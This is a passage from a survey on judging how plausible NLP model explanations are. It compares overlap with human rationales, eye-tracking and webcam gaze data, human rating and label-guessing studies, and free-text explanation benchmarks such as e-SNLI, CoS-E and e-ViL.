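An overlap score treats the human explanation as perfect, so any departure from it lowers the score. This stops making sense when people prefer the model's explanation. Brassard and colleagues' raters slightly preferred GPT-3.5's explanations for CommonsenseQA, which averaged 3.20, to the human-written ones from ECQA, which averaged 3.05. A model whose explanations became more like ECQA's would gain overlap but might be rated lower.

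A model can beat human agreement without producing better explanations if it is compared with the majority while people are compared with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge scored the same 168 images. The judge's kappa with the majority was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people. Its kappa with each person separately was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between people. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) warns that small samples can also push a score above the human ceiling by chance.

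If a model still leads in a fair comparison, it is better than another annotator at predicting what annotators mark. When labels have a right answer, this can be evidence of accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that agreement with combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. But rationales usually have no single right answer, and predicting them well includes predicting the annotators' habits.

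In *LiTEx*, two new annotators highlighted 201 e-SNLI items after seeing the label and a written explanation. Their IOU with each other was 0.889, but with the original highlights it was only 0.659 and 0.712. A model trained on e-SNLI that reached 0.80 against the original highlights would score higher than both new annotators. It might be better at identifying the words that matter, or it might have learned habits particular to the original annotators, who had been told to concentrate on non-obvious words.

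Researchers could score the same model against the new annotators' highlights. If its lead over people disappeared, the lead more likely came from the original annotators' habits. If it kept its lead, and readers who didn't know the source also preferred its highlights to the human ones, there would be a good case that its explanations were more plausible than the human ones.

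## Can eye movements serve as the human reference?

Highlights depend partly on the instructions that annotators receive. Eye tracking offers a reference without such instructions. A camera records where people look as they read and do the task, and researchers treat the words people look at longest as the most important. People don't have to justify their answer afterward or report reasons that, as Tan warns, they may not know.

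The drawback is that a reader may linger on a word because it is long, rare or grammatically awkward, even if the word has nothing to do with the decision.

### Sharpening blurred images

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) is one of the larger comparisons of human and model attention. Participants saw blurred pictures with questions about them, such as how many players are visible, and rubbed parts of the picture with the mouse to sharpen them. This produced a map of the regions each person had used. The researchers then ranked the regions by human attention and by a model's attention. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

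| Compared with a person's map | All human maps | Only maps that don't favour the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.62 | – |
| Map of where people look when there is no question | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| A spot in the centre of every picture | 0.46 | – |
| Best model | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Weaker model (SAN-2) | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The best model reaches 42% of the agreement between two people, but a map that marks the centre of every picture reaches 74%. Fel and colleagues had the same problem with their average map. People probably tend to ask about objects in the middle, so a map can agree with human maps without using the question. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that didn't favour the centre, the best model scored higher than the centre map, though the model's correlation with the human maps fell to 0.11.

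This is not strictly eye tracking, as the researchers point out. In the version they adopted, participants already knew the answer and had to sharpen as few regions as possible so that someone else could work it out. That task is closer to marking a rationale than to looking at a picture.

The team had also tried hiding the answer, but participants then sometimes missed things, for example counting two players and never sharpening the third. A second group saw only the sharpened pictures. They answered 75.2% of questions correctly using pictures sharpened by participants who hadn't known the answer, and 78.7% using pictures from those who had. With the original pictures, people answered 80.0% correctly.

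### What an eye tracker records

During reading, the eyes rest briefly on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to the next. Some jumps go back to words the reader has already passed. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual measures for each word, such as the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations, and total reading time, which adds up every fixation on the word, including later returns.

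Comparisons with models usually start from total reading time. Because some people read faster than others, researchers convert it into a share:

relative fixation duration = reading time on the word / reading time on the whole sentence

If one reader spends 400 of 2,000 milliseconds on "painfully" in the film sentence, and a slower reader spends 600 of 3,000, both have a relative fixation duration of 0.20. Researchers average each word's relative duration over all readers and calculate the rank correlation between these averages and an attribution method's scores. They usually calculate the correlation for each sentence and then average over sentences.

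This score depends on how a method ranks every word, unlike overlap with a hard rationale. A method scores higher for ranking "that" below "film", even though neither word is a reason for calling the review negative.

*Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a living survey from 2026, keeps track of the available datasets. Researchers have compared language models with gaze on these seven, among others:

| Dataset | Readers | What they read |
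|---|---|---|
| ZuCo | 12 in the first edition, 30 with the second | English sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia |
| GECO | 14 English, 19 Dutch | A whole Agatha Christie novel |
| PoTeC | 75 German | Passages from biology and physics textbooks |
| Russian Sentence Corpus | 103 Russian | Single sentences |
| MQA-RC | 23 English | Film plots, with questions |
| WebQAmGaze | 126 English, 51 Spanish, 19 German | Short texts, with questions |
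| OASST-ETC | 24, all fluent in English | Pairs of responses to a prompt |

### Longer words get longer looks

Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, compared reading times with BERT's importance scores for each word. They hid each word in turn, had BERT predict it from the rest of the sentence, and used gradients to measure how much each remaining word affected the prediction. A word's score is its total effect across these predictions. They also tried using the attention weights in BERT's last layer as scores.

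These are the average rank correlations with people's reading times, alongside those for two simple properties of the words:

| What ranks the words | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's gradients | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| BERT's last-layer attention | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Word frequency | −0.36 | −0.52 |

Hollenstein and Beinborn conclude that gradients could be a cognitively more plausible way to interpret language models than attention. However, word length matches readers' gaze better than either, and nobody would accept a word's length as the reason for a decision. BERT's gradients also correlate with word length (0.65 and 0.72), so length could account for much of their agreement with gaze.

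Ranking the words in the film sentence by length would put "painfully" far above "dull", but Anna, Ben and Carla all marked "dull" and only Anna marked "painfully". Word length plays much the same role in reading as the centre of the picture does in images, so a method's score means very little unless it beats the score from word length alone.

Readers also slow down for rare words and difficult grammar, and speed up when a familiar name recurs. They see more than the word they are looking at. According to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), people who read from left to right take in about 3 to 4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14 to 15 to the right. Someone looking at "dull" could therefore also pick up much of "painfully slow". The readers in OASST-ETC never looked directly at about half of the words.

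Screen layout also affects where people look. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people comparing two chatbot responses side by side focused on the opening words of the right-hand response but on the top middle of the left-hand one.

Word length also correlates with reading time in languages other than English. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, found correlations of 0.61 in Russian and 0.85 in German. BERT-type models matched readers best in German as well, at about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 in Russian and Dutch. First-layer attention often did about as well as gradients, while last-layer attention did worse.

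The team also tested how much of the variation in reading time each method could explain, this time pooling the words from all sentences. The order of the methods changed, and in Dutch, last-layer attention explained 51% of the variation and gradients 27%.

Sentence length may be responsible. The average word gets 20% of the reading time in a five-word sentence but only 2.5% in a 40-word sentence. If a model spreads its attention almost evenly over each sentence, the weights would follow the same pattern without distinguishing important words from unimportant ones. Consistent with this, all three attention-based methods explained nearly the same amount in Dutch, between 51% and 53%. Comparing words only within the same sentence avoids the problem.

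### Reading for a purpose

Gaze would be a better substitute for rationales if it changed with the decision a reader has to make. Researchers can check this with the ZuCo dataset, whose readers sometimes read normally and sometimes had a task. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to look for a particular relation, such as where somebody worked, in Wikipedia sentences.

In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used recordings from 12 of these readers. They used attention flow as well as raw attention weights. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes between a model's layers and calculates how much can flow from a late layer back to each word.

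They compared it with two methods that use no information about the task. One was the E-Z Reader, a model from psychology that simulates eye movements using rules based on factors such as how predictable a word is. The other gave rarer words higher scores.

On film reviews, both rivals matched readers better than attention flow did. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT's attention flow came first and the E-Z Reader second. For 48 Wikipedia sentences, the dataset has recordings of both normal reading and reading with a task:

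| What ranks the words | Normal reading | Looking for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| The same after training on the task | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| BERT's last-layer attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The same after training on the task | 0.15 | 0.23 |

People's reading times in normal reading and in reading with a task correlate at 0.72. Attention flow, the E-Z Reader model and word rarity all match normal reading better than task reading, and training BERT on the task doesn't bring its attention flow any closer to human gaze. Attention flow therefore seems to match human readers mostly in general reading habits. Training does bring last-layer attention closer to task reading, but the match starts so low that it remains poor.

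The results for gradients are somewhat different. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) also used ZuCo, but computed gradients for the decision that readers had to make rather than for filling in missing words. Training on the sentiment task raised the correlation between gradients and eye movements from 0.55 to 0.61 for the smaller BERT model and from 0.40 to 0.49 for the smaller GPT-2 model. There were exceptions, such as the larger BERT model, where the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.57. Whether learning the readers' task makes a model more like them therefore depends on the attribution method.

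These figures compare models with the average of all readers. When the smaller BERT model is compared with one reader at a time, its correlation falls from 0.61 to 0.41. As with highlights, a high score against the average doesn't mean that a method predicts any particular person well.

### Gaze, accuracy and faithfulness

A model doesn't have to resemble human readers to do well. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 23 people as they read film plots and answered questions about them. They trained nine versions of each of three kinds of network and compared the networks' attention with the readers' gaze.

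| Network | Accuracy | Correlation between correct answers and distance from human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 83% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91% | −0.16 (not significant) |

The two older kinds of network, LSTM and CNN, did better on the texts where their attention was closer to human gaze. XLNet was the most accurate, but its attention was less like human gaze than the LSTM's, and there was no clear link between that similarity and its accuracy. This is weak evidence that no link exists. Sood and colleagues chose their 32 texts according to whether the older networks could handle them, and XLNet answered nearly all the questions correctly, so its accuracy varied little across the texts.

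In the ZuCo study, Brandl and colleagues also tested whether scores that resemble gaze are more faithful. They gave a trained BERT model the words of each text a few at a time, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked the probability it assigned to the correct label. If a ranking is faithful, the probability should rise after only a few words.

Adding words by their scores from two small networks, trained from scratch on the task, worked best, though these scores matched human gaze much less closely than attention flow did. Adding words by rarity, which matches gaze quite well, worked worse than adding them at random.

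The small networks concentrated their scores on a few words, while human gaze and attention flow were spread much more widely. On film reviews, one of the small networks favoured adjectives, which often carry the sentiment, whereas gaze and most of the other rankings tended to put nouns first. The researchers conclude that widely spread scores tend to be less faithful.

Gaze did better on the relation-finding task, where people's reading times ranked just behind the two small networks and ahead of attention flow. The test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because the best scores came from other networks rather than the BERT model they were supposed to explain, and the researchers tracked the correct label rather than the one BERT had chosen. A ranking could therefore do well by finding strong evidence for the right answer, whether or not BERT normally relied on it. Morger and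 colleagues state explicitly that similarity to gaze is not evidence for or against faithfulness.

### Tracking eyes with a webcam

In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) say that laboratory eye tracking costs at least as much as collecting rationales, so they looked at recordings from ordinary webcams. In the WebQAmGaze dataset, 126 people read in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. Each reader saw a question, then a text of about 80 to 100 words that contained the answer. The rationale was the answer itself, usually two or three words long.

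The first test was whether reading times could identify the answer words. It used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer word has a longer reading time than a randomly chosen other word. The mean was about 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German, compared with 0.5 for chance.

A score of 0.6 falls well short of pinpointing the answer. In an average English text, it means that readers spend longer on about 38 of the 94 other words than on a typical answer word. Layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to four language models, scored between 0.67 and 0.96. This comparison somewhat favours the models because it leaves out questions they answered badly.

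The second test matters more for plausibility scores. The team ranked five attribution methods by how well they agreed with gaze, and again by agreement with the marked answers. Across four models and three languages, the two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12 model-language combinations, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.97.

This is encouraging, but weaker than it sounds. A correlation of 0.52 across only five methods would be far from significant, so the calculation probably pools the three training runs of each model. Those runs are not independent evidence. The two references also differed consistently, with first-layer attention tending to rank higher against gaze than against the marked answers. Someone choosing between first-layer attention and another method could therefore get a different winner by switching to gaze.

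#### Poor recordings

Before each session, the software checks how accurately it estimates where a person is looking. Average accuracy was 31% for the English recordings, 38% for the Spanish and 39% for the German. Accuracy shouldn't depend on language, so the differences presumably come from the participants' equipment and surroundings, which makes it risky to compare languages in this dataset.

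Better equipment only partly solves the problem. Brandl and colleagues recorded ten people at their university, all with the same laptop and lighting, and accuracy still ranged from 11% to 70%. The four participants who wore glasses averaged 20%, compared with 54% for the other six, probably because lenses reflect light. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but a study that ignores glasses could easily end up with better data from some groups than from others. The researchers recommend asking participants whether they wear glasses.

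Recording quality seems to affect the results. On two sets of English texts, 19 unpaid volunteers had the most accurate recordings, and their median ROC-AUC was between 0.77 and 0.81. However, removing the worst recordings from the full dataset barely improved the scores.

Gaze also matched the answer less well when the answer came late in the text. Readers may stop once they have found an early answer, which leaves fewer irrelevant words in the recording. People who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly, so long reading times can be a sign of confusion rather than of useful evidence.

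Mouse tracking is another cheap option besides webcams. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes webcams as too unreliable for the small eye movements of reading. Its annotators instead use a mouse to uncover the text bit by bit while they decide which of two texts they prefer. This works remotely and tracks ordinary reading fairly closely, though people move a mouse more deliberately than their eyes.

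### Gaze and large language models

Most of these comparisons use BERT and similar models, which process a whole text in both directions. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues extended them to larger models such as Llama and Mistral, which process text from left to right. In their study, 24 readers judged pairs of responses to prompts from OASST1, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations with an assistant. Up to three people read each pair, and the researchers compared the readers' reading times with the models' attention.

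BERT-type models matched the readers better than the larger models did, and newer versions of Llama matched them less well than Llama 2 did. Training on human preferences didn't consistently improve the match. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally resembled readers more than either the version trained to follow instructions or a related model trained to predict which responses people prefer did.

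The study measured how much attention each word receives from the others. In a left-to-right model, later words can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so early words have more chances to receive attention. Hollenstein and Beinborn had warned that left-to-right processing would distort such comparisons. The results therefore don't show that newer models have less human-like reasons. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also picked the layer that matched gaze best for each model, which makes all the scores somewhat higher than they would be on new data.

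The readers spent longer per word on the responses that OASST1 labels as worse, though the differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. As the researchers had expected, gaze carried information about preferences, but longer reading times cannot be taken as a sign of approval.

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares text-only models with related models that also process images. In two pairs, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, the image-capable model's attention better predicted how often readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. But the two kinds of model were practically equal at predicting readers' brain activity, so how human a model appears can depend on which measure of reading is used.

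### What gaze can replace

Gaze is most useful as a rough check where nobody can collect good rationales, for example in a language with few annotators. If one attribution method is far more plausible than another, reading times will probably show it. When methods are similarly plausible, the noise and the preference for first-layer attention make gaze unreliable for ranking them. Brandl and colleagues say that webcam recordings cannot yet fully replace high-quality rationales. Any study that uses gaze should also report how well word length and word frequency do on the same texts.

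Even with better cameras, eye tracking would miss some of what a highlight records. Someone judging the film sentence might look at "good" for a long time because it clashes with the rest of the sentence. An eye tracker would record how long they looked, but not whether the word counted for or against the label "negative". Anna answered that question by leaving "good" unmarked.

Researchers could get closer to people's reasons by recording eye movements on the same sentences with and without a task, as ZuCo does for 48 sentences, and scoring explanation methods against the difference. Word length and rarity are the same in both readings, so their effects should largely cancel out. The remaining signal would be small and noisy, and 48 sentences and 12 readers are probably too few to measure it well.

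## What do people judge when they rate or choose between highlighted explanations?

Showing people the highlights and asking what they think is more direct than using overlap scores or eye tracking, but their answers depend a lot on the question.

Suppose a model wrongly labels the sentence "A dull, painfully slow film that wastes a very good cast" as positive, and its explanation highlights "very good cast". A reader asked whether the highlight supports the label "positive" could fairly say yes, but would say no if asked whether it is a convincing reason to call the whole sentence positive. A researcher might instead show the reader only the three highlighted words and ask them to guess the label. The reader would guess "positive", which is a success if the aim is to guess the model's label and a failure if the aim is to guess the correct one.

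Some researchers have people rate one explanation at a time on a scale. Others have them choose between two explanations of the same text, put several in order, or guess the label from the highlights alone. Rating scales make it easy to add more explanation methods to a comparison, but one person's 3 may be another's 4. Choices and rankings avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the preferred explanation was good.

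| What people do | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Choose the highlights that best support the label | Convincingness |
| Rate how easy the highlights are to read | Clarity |
| Guess the label from the highlights alone | Adequacy |
| Rate how much the explanation helps them check the answer | Usefulness |
| Rate how much they trust the system | Trust, which also depends on how often the system seems right |

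Asking people to rate several qualities doesn't guarantee that they judge each one separately. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) reports ratings of three methods on 100 film reviews for usefulness, completeness and fluency, and the methods ranked in the same order on all three. The top method may be best in every respect, or people may have formed one general impression and based all three ratings on it.

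### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two neural networks that classify film reviews by giving each sentence a weight. One learned its weights partly from the human rationales of Zaidan and colleagues, while the other used ordinary attention. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review, each with one network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, along with the label. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said the two were equal. A second test compared the attention network's three sentences with three random ones.

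The study used the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly. At least two reliable workers had to agree on each result:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rationales vs attention | 72 (43%) | 34 (20%) | 60 (36%) |
| Attention vs random sentences | 95 (57%) | 26 (16%) | 45 (27%) |

The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn such choices into a ranking. It gives each method a strength, s, and assumes that

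P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so random sentences can be given a strength of 1. Without the ties, attention has a strength of 95/26, or 3.7, and the network trained on rationales has a strength of 3.7 × 72/34, or 7.7. The model predicts that people would prefer the trained network to random sentences in 7.7/8.7 of cases, or 89%. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the ranking stays the same, but the strengths fall to 2.4 and 3.9 and the prediction to 79%.

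With only two comparisons, the strengths fit the data perfectly, so the data can't test the model. Comparing the trained network directly with random sentences would test it. If the result were far from the model's prediction, one strength per method would be a poor summary of people's choices, perhaps because people look for relevance in one pair and readability in another.

The examples suggest why workers preferred the trained network. For one positive review, the network's top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while attention's was a plot detail about New York society. The workers' preference is good evidence that learning from human rationales makes highlights more convincing as support for a correct label.

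The study provides little evidence about mistakes, since the published accuracies imply that both networks were wrong on only about nine reviews. In those cases, Strout and colleagues noticed that the trained network tended to highlight support for the wrong label, while attention highlighted more support for the correct one. Workers who are asked which highlights support the label would probably prefer the trained network's here too, although the attention network's would be more likely to alert a reader to the error.

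### Guessing the label from the highlights

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, present a system called FRESH. One model scores the words in a text, and a separate classifier sees only the highest-scoring part. The researchers then put people in the classifier's place. For 100 texts each from Movie Reviews and MultiRC, three people saw only the rationale, guessed the label, and rated their confidence and how easy the rationale was to read (from 1 to 5). The researchers compared FRESH with human rationales, random selections and an earlier system by Lei and colleagues, using both unbroken passages and scattered words:

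| Rationale | Movies: correct guesses | Movies: readability | MultiRC: correct guesses | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| Random passage | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Lei, passage | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Lei, words | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| FRESH, passage | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, words | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

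On Movie Reviews, people found a random passage as readable as a human rationale. People therefore give high readability ratings mostly to unbroken text, whether or not it contains a reason for the label.

Random passages also did well on the guessing task because they were long, which makes the 92% much less impressive than it would look on its own. The rationales covered about 30% of each film review, or roughly 220 tokens, and almost any passage of that length reveals the writer's opinion. FRESH's passages beat random ones by 8 percentage points on Movie Reviews and 4 on MultiRC. With 100 texts, chance could easily explain the smaller gap and might explain the larger one.

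Jain and colleagues counted a guess as right if it matched the correct label. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, used the model's label instead, so a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction counted as a success. They argue that such explanations can help people understand a model's weaknesses. Guessing the label was one of three tasks on which they compared nine explanation methods, using Amazon product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. A right answer scored 1 if the person was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5 respectively.

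In another task, people saw the highlights of a good model and a worse one and chose the more reasonable model. In the third, they saw an uncertain prediction, its probability, and text fragments for and against it, and had to guess the correct label. These are some of the average scores for the abstracts:

| Method | Choose the better model | Guess the model's label | Correct an uncertain prediction |
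|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Random phrases | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

LIME was clearly the best of the nine methods for conveying the model's label, but it did not help people correct uncertain predictions. LRP did best on the other two tasks, though neither score is high. It is therefore meaningless to say that people "preferred" one method without naming the task.

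On the Amazon reviews, LIME conveyed the model's label almost as well when the model was wrong (0.64) as when it was right (0.74). LRP's phrases scored 0.45 for correct predictions but only 0.08 for wrong ones. A study limited to correct predictions would have missed much of the difference between the two methods.

Showing people the model's label can also influence their answers more than the explanation does. On uncertain predictions about Amazon reviews, random phrases scored 0.54 when the model was right and −0.55 when it was wrong. The phrases gave people no useful evidence, so they seem to have gone along with the model. LIME scored similarly, at 0.50 and −0.45.

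Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that, when two explanations were similar in meaning, people favoured the one with more highlighted fragments. Some participants marked down fragments that started or ended in a strange place, such as one that ran from the end of one sentence into "In this paper, we". These preferences can raise or lower the ratings of methods that select phrases or sentences, even when the reasons they identify are no better or worse.

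### How the display changes what people see

People may interpret the same highlighting differently. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 review sentences each, with random amounts of red behind the words. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. If they had judged only by the colours, nothing else about the word should have affected their ratings.

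In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with Wikipedia sentences and 64 people. The table gives the F statistic for each factor. A larger F is stronger evidence that the factor affected the ratings, but F also depends on the amount of data, so it only roughly indicates the size of the effect.

| Factor | Review sentences | Wikipedia sentences |
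|---|---|---|
| Colour intensity | 728.9 | 580.9 |
| Word length | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| How far into the experiment the sentence came | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Colour rank within the sentence | 4.4 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Positive or negative sentiment of the word | 1.6 | Not tested |

Colour mattered by far the most, so people broadly understood the display. Word length distorted the ratings most consistently. In the review sentences, importance ratings rose with word length, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area, but fell beyond about eight letters. In a German version of the study, with 25 people, word length and capital letters both affected ratings. On the statistical model's internal scale, words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 higher than lower-case words, and words with an initial capital scored 0.41 higher.

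People also rated words with strong sentiment as more important to the model than their colour implied. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Although the question was about the model, people partly answered it from their own opinion of the sentence, so plausibility can influence answers that aren't meant to measure it.

Jacovi and colleagues found that the colour of neighbouring words also affects how important people think a word is. If "New" has a stronger colour than "York", people may rate "York" as more important because they read the two as a unit. A strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour can make a word seem less important. These effects were small (the largest F was 1.5), and their direction changed somewhat when real SHAP scores replaced random ones.

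In a further experiment with 60 people, Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, which give every word the same space. The effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained.

None of these experiments measured which explanation people found more convincing, but similar distortions probably affect preferences too. They would favour one method over another if the two tend to highlight different kinds of words. The effects are too small to reverse a large difference between methods but could determine the result of a close comparison.

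### Do ratings agree with overlap scores?

The preference for Strout and colleagues' trained network suggests that learning to imitate human rationales can also make highlights more convincing. But two highlights can overlap equally with a human rationale and still differ in quality. In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues give the example "He's not too bad", where a person marks "not", "too" and "bad" as the reason for a positive label. Highlighting "not" and "bad" matches as many of these words as highlighting "too" and "bad", but the second choice leaves out the negation.

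Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, tested the relation on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The systems highlight whole sentences as evidence for an answer. One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The human rationale has two sentences, one placing the town in the Kalahari and one giving the desert's area. If a system highlights the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the town, its F1 score is 0.5, but a reader can't check the answer.

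Forty people each saw 25 questions with the output of one of three models, or with the correct answers and human rationales. They judged whether each answer was right. The original model selected its answer and evidence separately. One variant answered using only the sentences it selected, and the other was trained with a penalty for answers that didn't match their evidence.

| Model | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Increase in users' correct judgements |
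|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 85.3 | 79.3 | – |
| Answers only from selected sentences | 78.8 | 85.5 | 80.1 | 9.2% |
| Training penalty | 66.8 | 93.3 | 75.6 | 10.8% |

The model with the lowest F1 helped users most. It highlighted more irrelevant sentences but missed fewer useful ones, which may be a good trade for someone checking an answer. But the study compared only three models. Two unrelated rankings of three items will match exactly or be exact opposites a third of the time, so the study's correlations mean very little.

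Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence from a larger study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. They evaluated ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random evidence. Five raters per system each judged 25 questions. The raters scored whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached it.

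Most correlations between the automatic scores and people's responses were below 0.5 on Kendall's tau. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings agree on the order of 75% of pairs. The leaderboard's main score, which combines the overlap of answers and evidence, had a moderate correlation with ratings of whether people understood how the model got its answer. For most other combinations of score and response, the system with the higher overlap would often be the one people rated lower.

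The researchers also looked for groups of measures that rise and fall together. People's ratings of answer correctness grouped with the automatic answer scores, but their ratings of explanations did not group with evidence F1. The different explanation ratings grouped with one another, which again suggests that people may not separate the qualities researchers ask about.

Some of the weak agreement may be noise. Each person saw only one system, so a system could get low ratings because its five raters happened to be strict. The study also reports that the leaderboard score became less closely related to ratings over time, as developers competed to improve it. That is plausible, but ten real systems spread over several years are too few to establish a trend.

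Both studies used whole sentences, and results might differ for single words. The word-level ratings in *UNIREX* also differed from the overlap scores, largely because one method imitated human rationales while predicting the wrong label. Overlap is probably a reasonable guide to people's preferences when predictions are correct and the methods differ greatly, but it is a poor substitute for asking people when predictions are often wrong or the scores are close.

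### What a study should report

Readers need to know the exact question participants were asked, because people can choose different explanations depending on whether they are asked which one supports the label or which one helps them check the answer. Schuff and colleagues (2020) print every question, show the screens that participants saw, and report discarding 12.1% of responses.

A study should also report whether people saw the model's label and whether that label was correct. Results for correct and incorrect predictions should be in separate columns, as in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, because an average can hide that a method fails whenever the model is wrong. If people guess labels, the study should specify whether they are trying to guess the model's label or the correct one.

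The number of texts and the number of raters per text both matter. Three raters for each of 100 texts produce 300 ratings, but those ratings cover only 100 texts. Adding raters makes the combined judgment on each text more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other texts.

Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. Strout and colleagues report that three workers were enough to produce a majority on over 90% of reviews, but if three people choose at random among three options, at least two will agree 78% of the time. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, Fleiss' kappa, which makes this correction, was about 0.05 on the Amazon reviews for choosing the better model and 0.27 for guessing the model's label. People barely agreed on which model was more reasonable, so a ranking of methods based on their choices would be mostly noise.

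Finally, people should also judge random highlights of the same length and layout, as they did in Jain and colleagues' study.

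## How are explanations written in plain language judged and scored?

A highlight can only mark words that are in the input. This was a problem for e-SNLI annotators when they had to justify the label "neutral" and the reason was that a sentence didn't mention whether a man was running. A free-text explanation, written in ordinary sentences, can describe what is missing or bring in outside knowledge. But it doesn't mark positions in the input, so IOU and token F1 can't score it. Counting how many input words an explanation repeats would mostly reward copying.

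Both e-SNLI and CoS-E contain written explanations as well as highlights. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the second is "A man is touching a truck." The annotator explained the label "entailment" by writing "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

For CoS-E, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, give the question "What is the result of applying for job?" The correct answer is "being employed". These are explanations from CoS-E, from ECQA (the improved set for the same questions) and from the language model GPT-3:

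| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| CoS-E | "being employed applying for job" |
| ECQA | "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed", plus a sentence ruling out the other answers |
| GPT-3 | Applying for a job can lead to employment, "which is a positive outcome" |

### What people are asked

Researchers usually ask whether an explanation justifies the answer, whether it is true, whether it adds information and whether it is clear. The CoS-E text runs the question and answer together, so it justifies nothing. The ECQA text is somewhat ungrammatical, but it supplies a relevant missing step, the interview. GPT-3's sentence is clear and true, but it adds only that having a job is good, which is irrelevant to the answer. All three raters preferred GPT-3's sentence to the CoS-E text, and two preferred it to the ECQA text.

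*e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, scores explanations only on whether they justify the answer. Raters choose yes, weak yes, weak no or no, which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They also pick out an explanation's main shortcomings, such as a wrong description of the image, but these don't affect the score. Raters first answer the question themselves, and the researchers discard their rating if they get it wrong. Each rater then judges a human-written explanation and a model's for the same image without knowing which is which. Otherwise, raters who saw only one model's poor explanations might become lenient.

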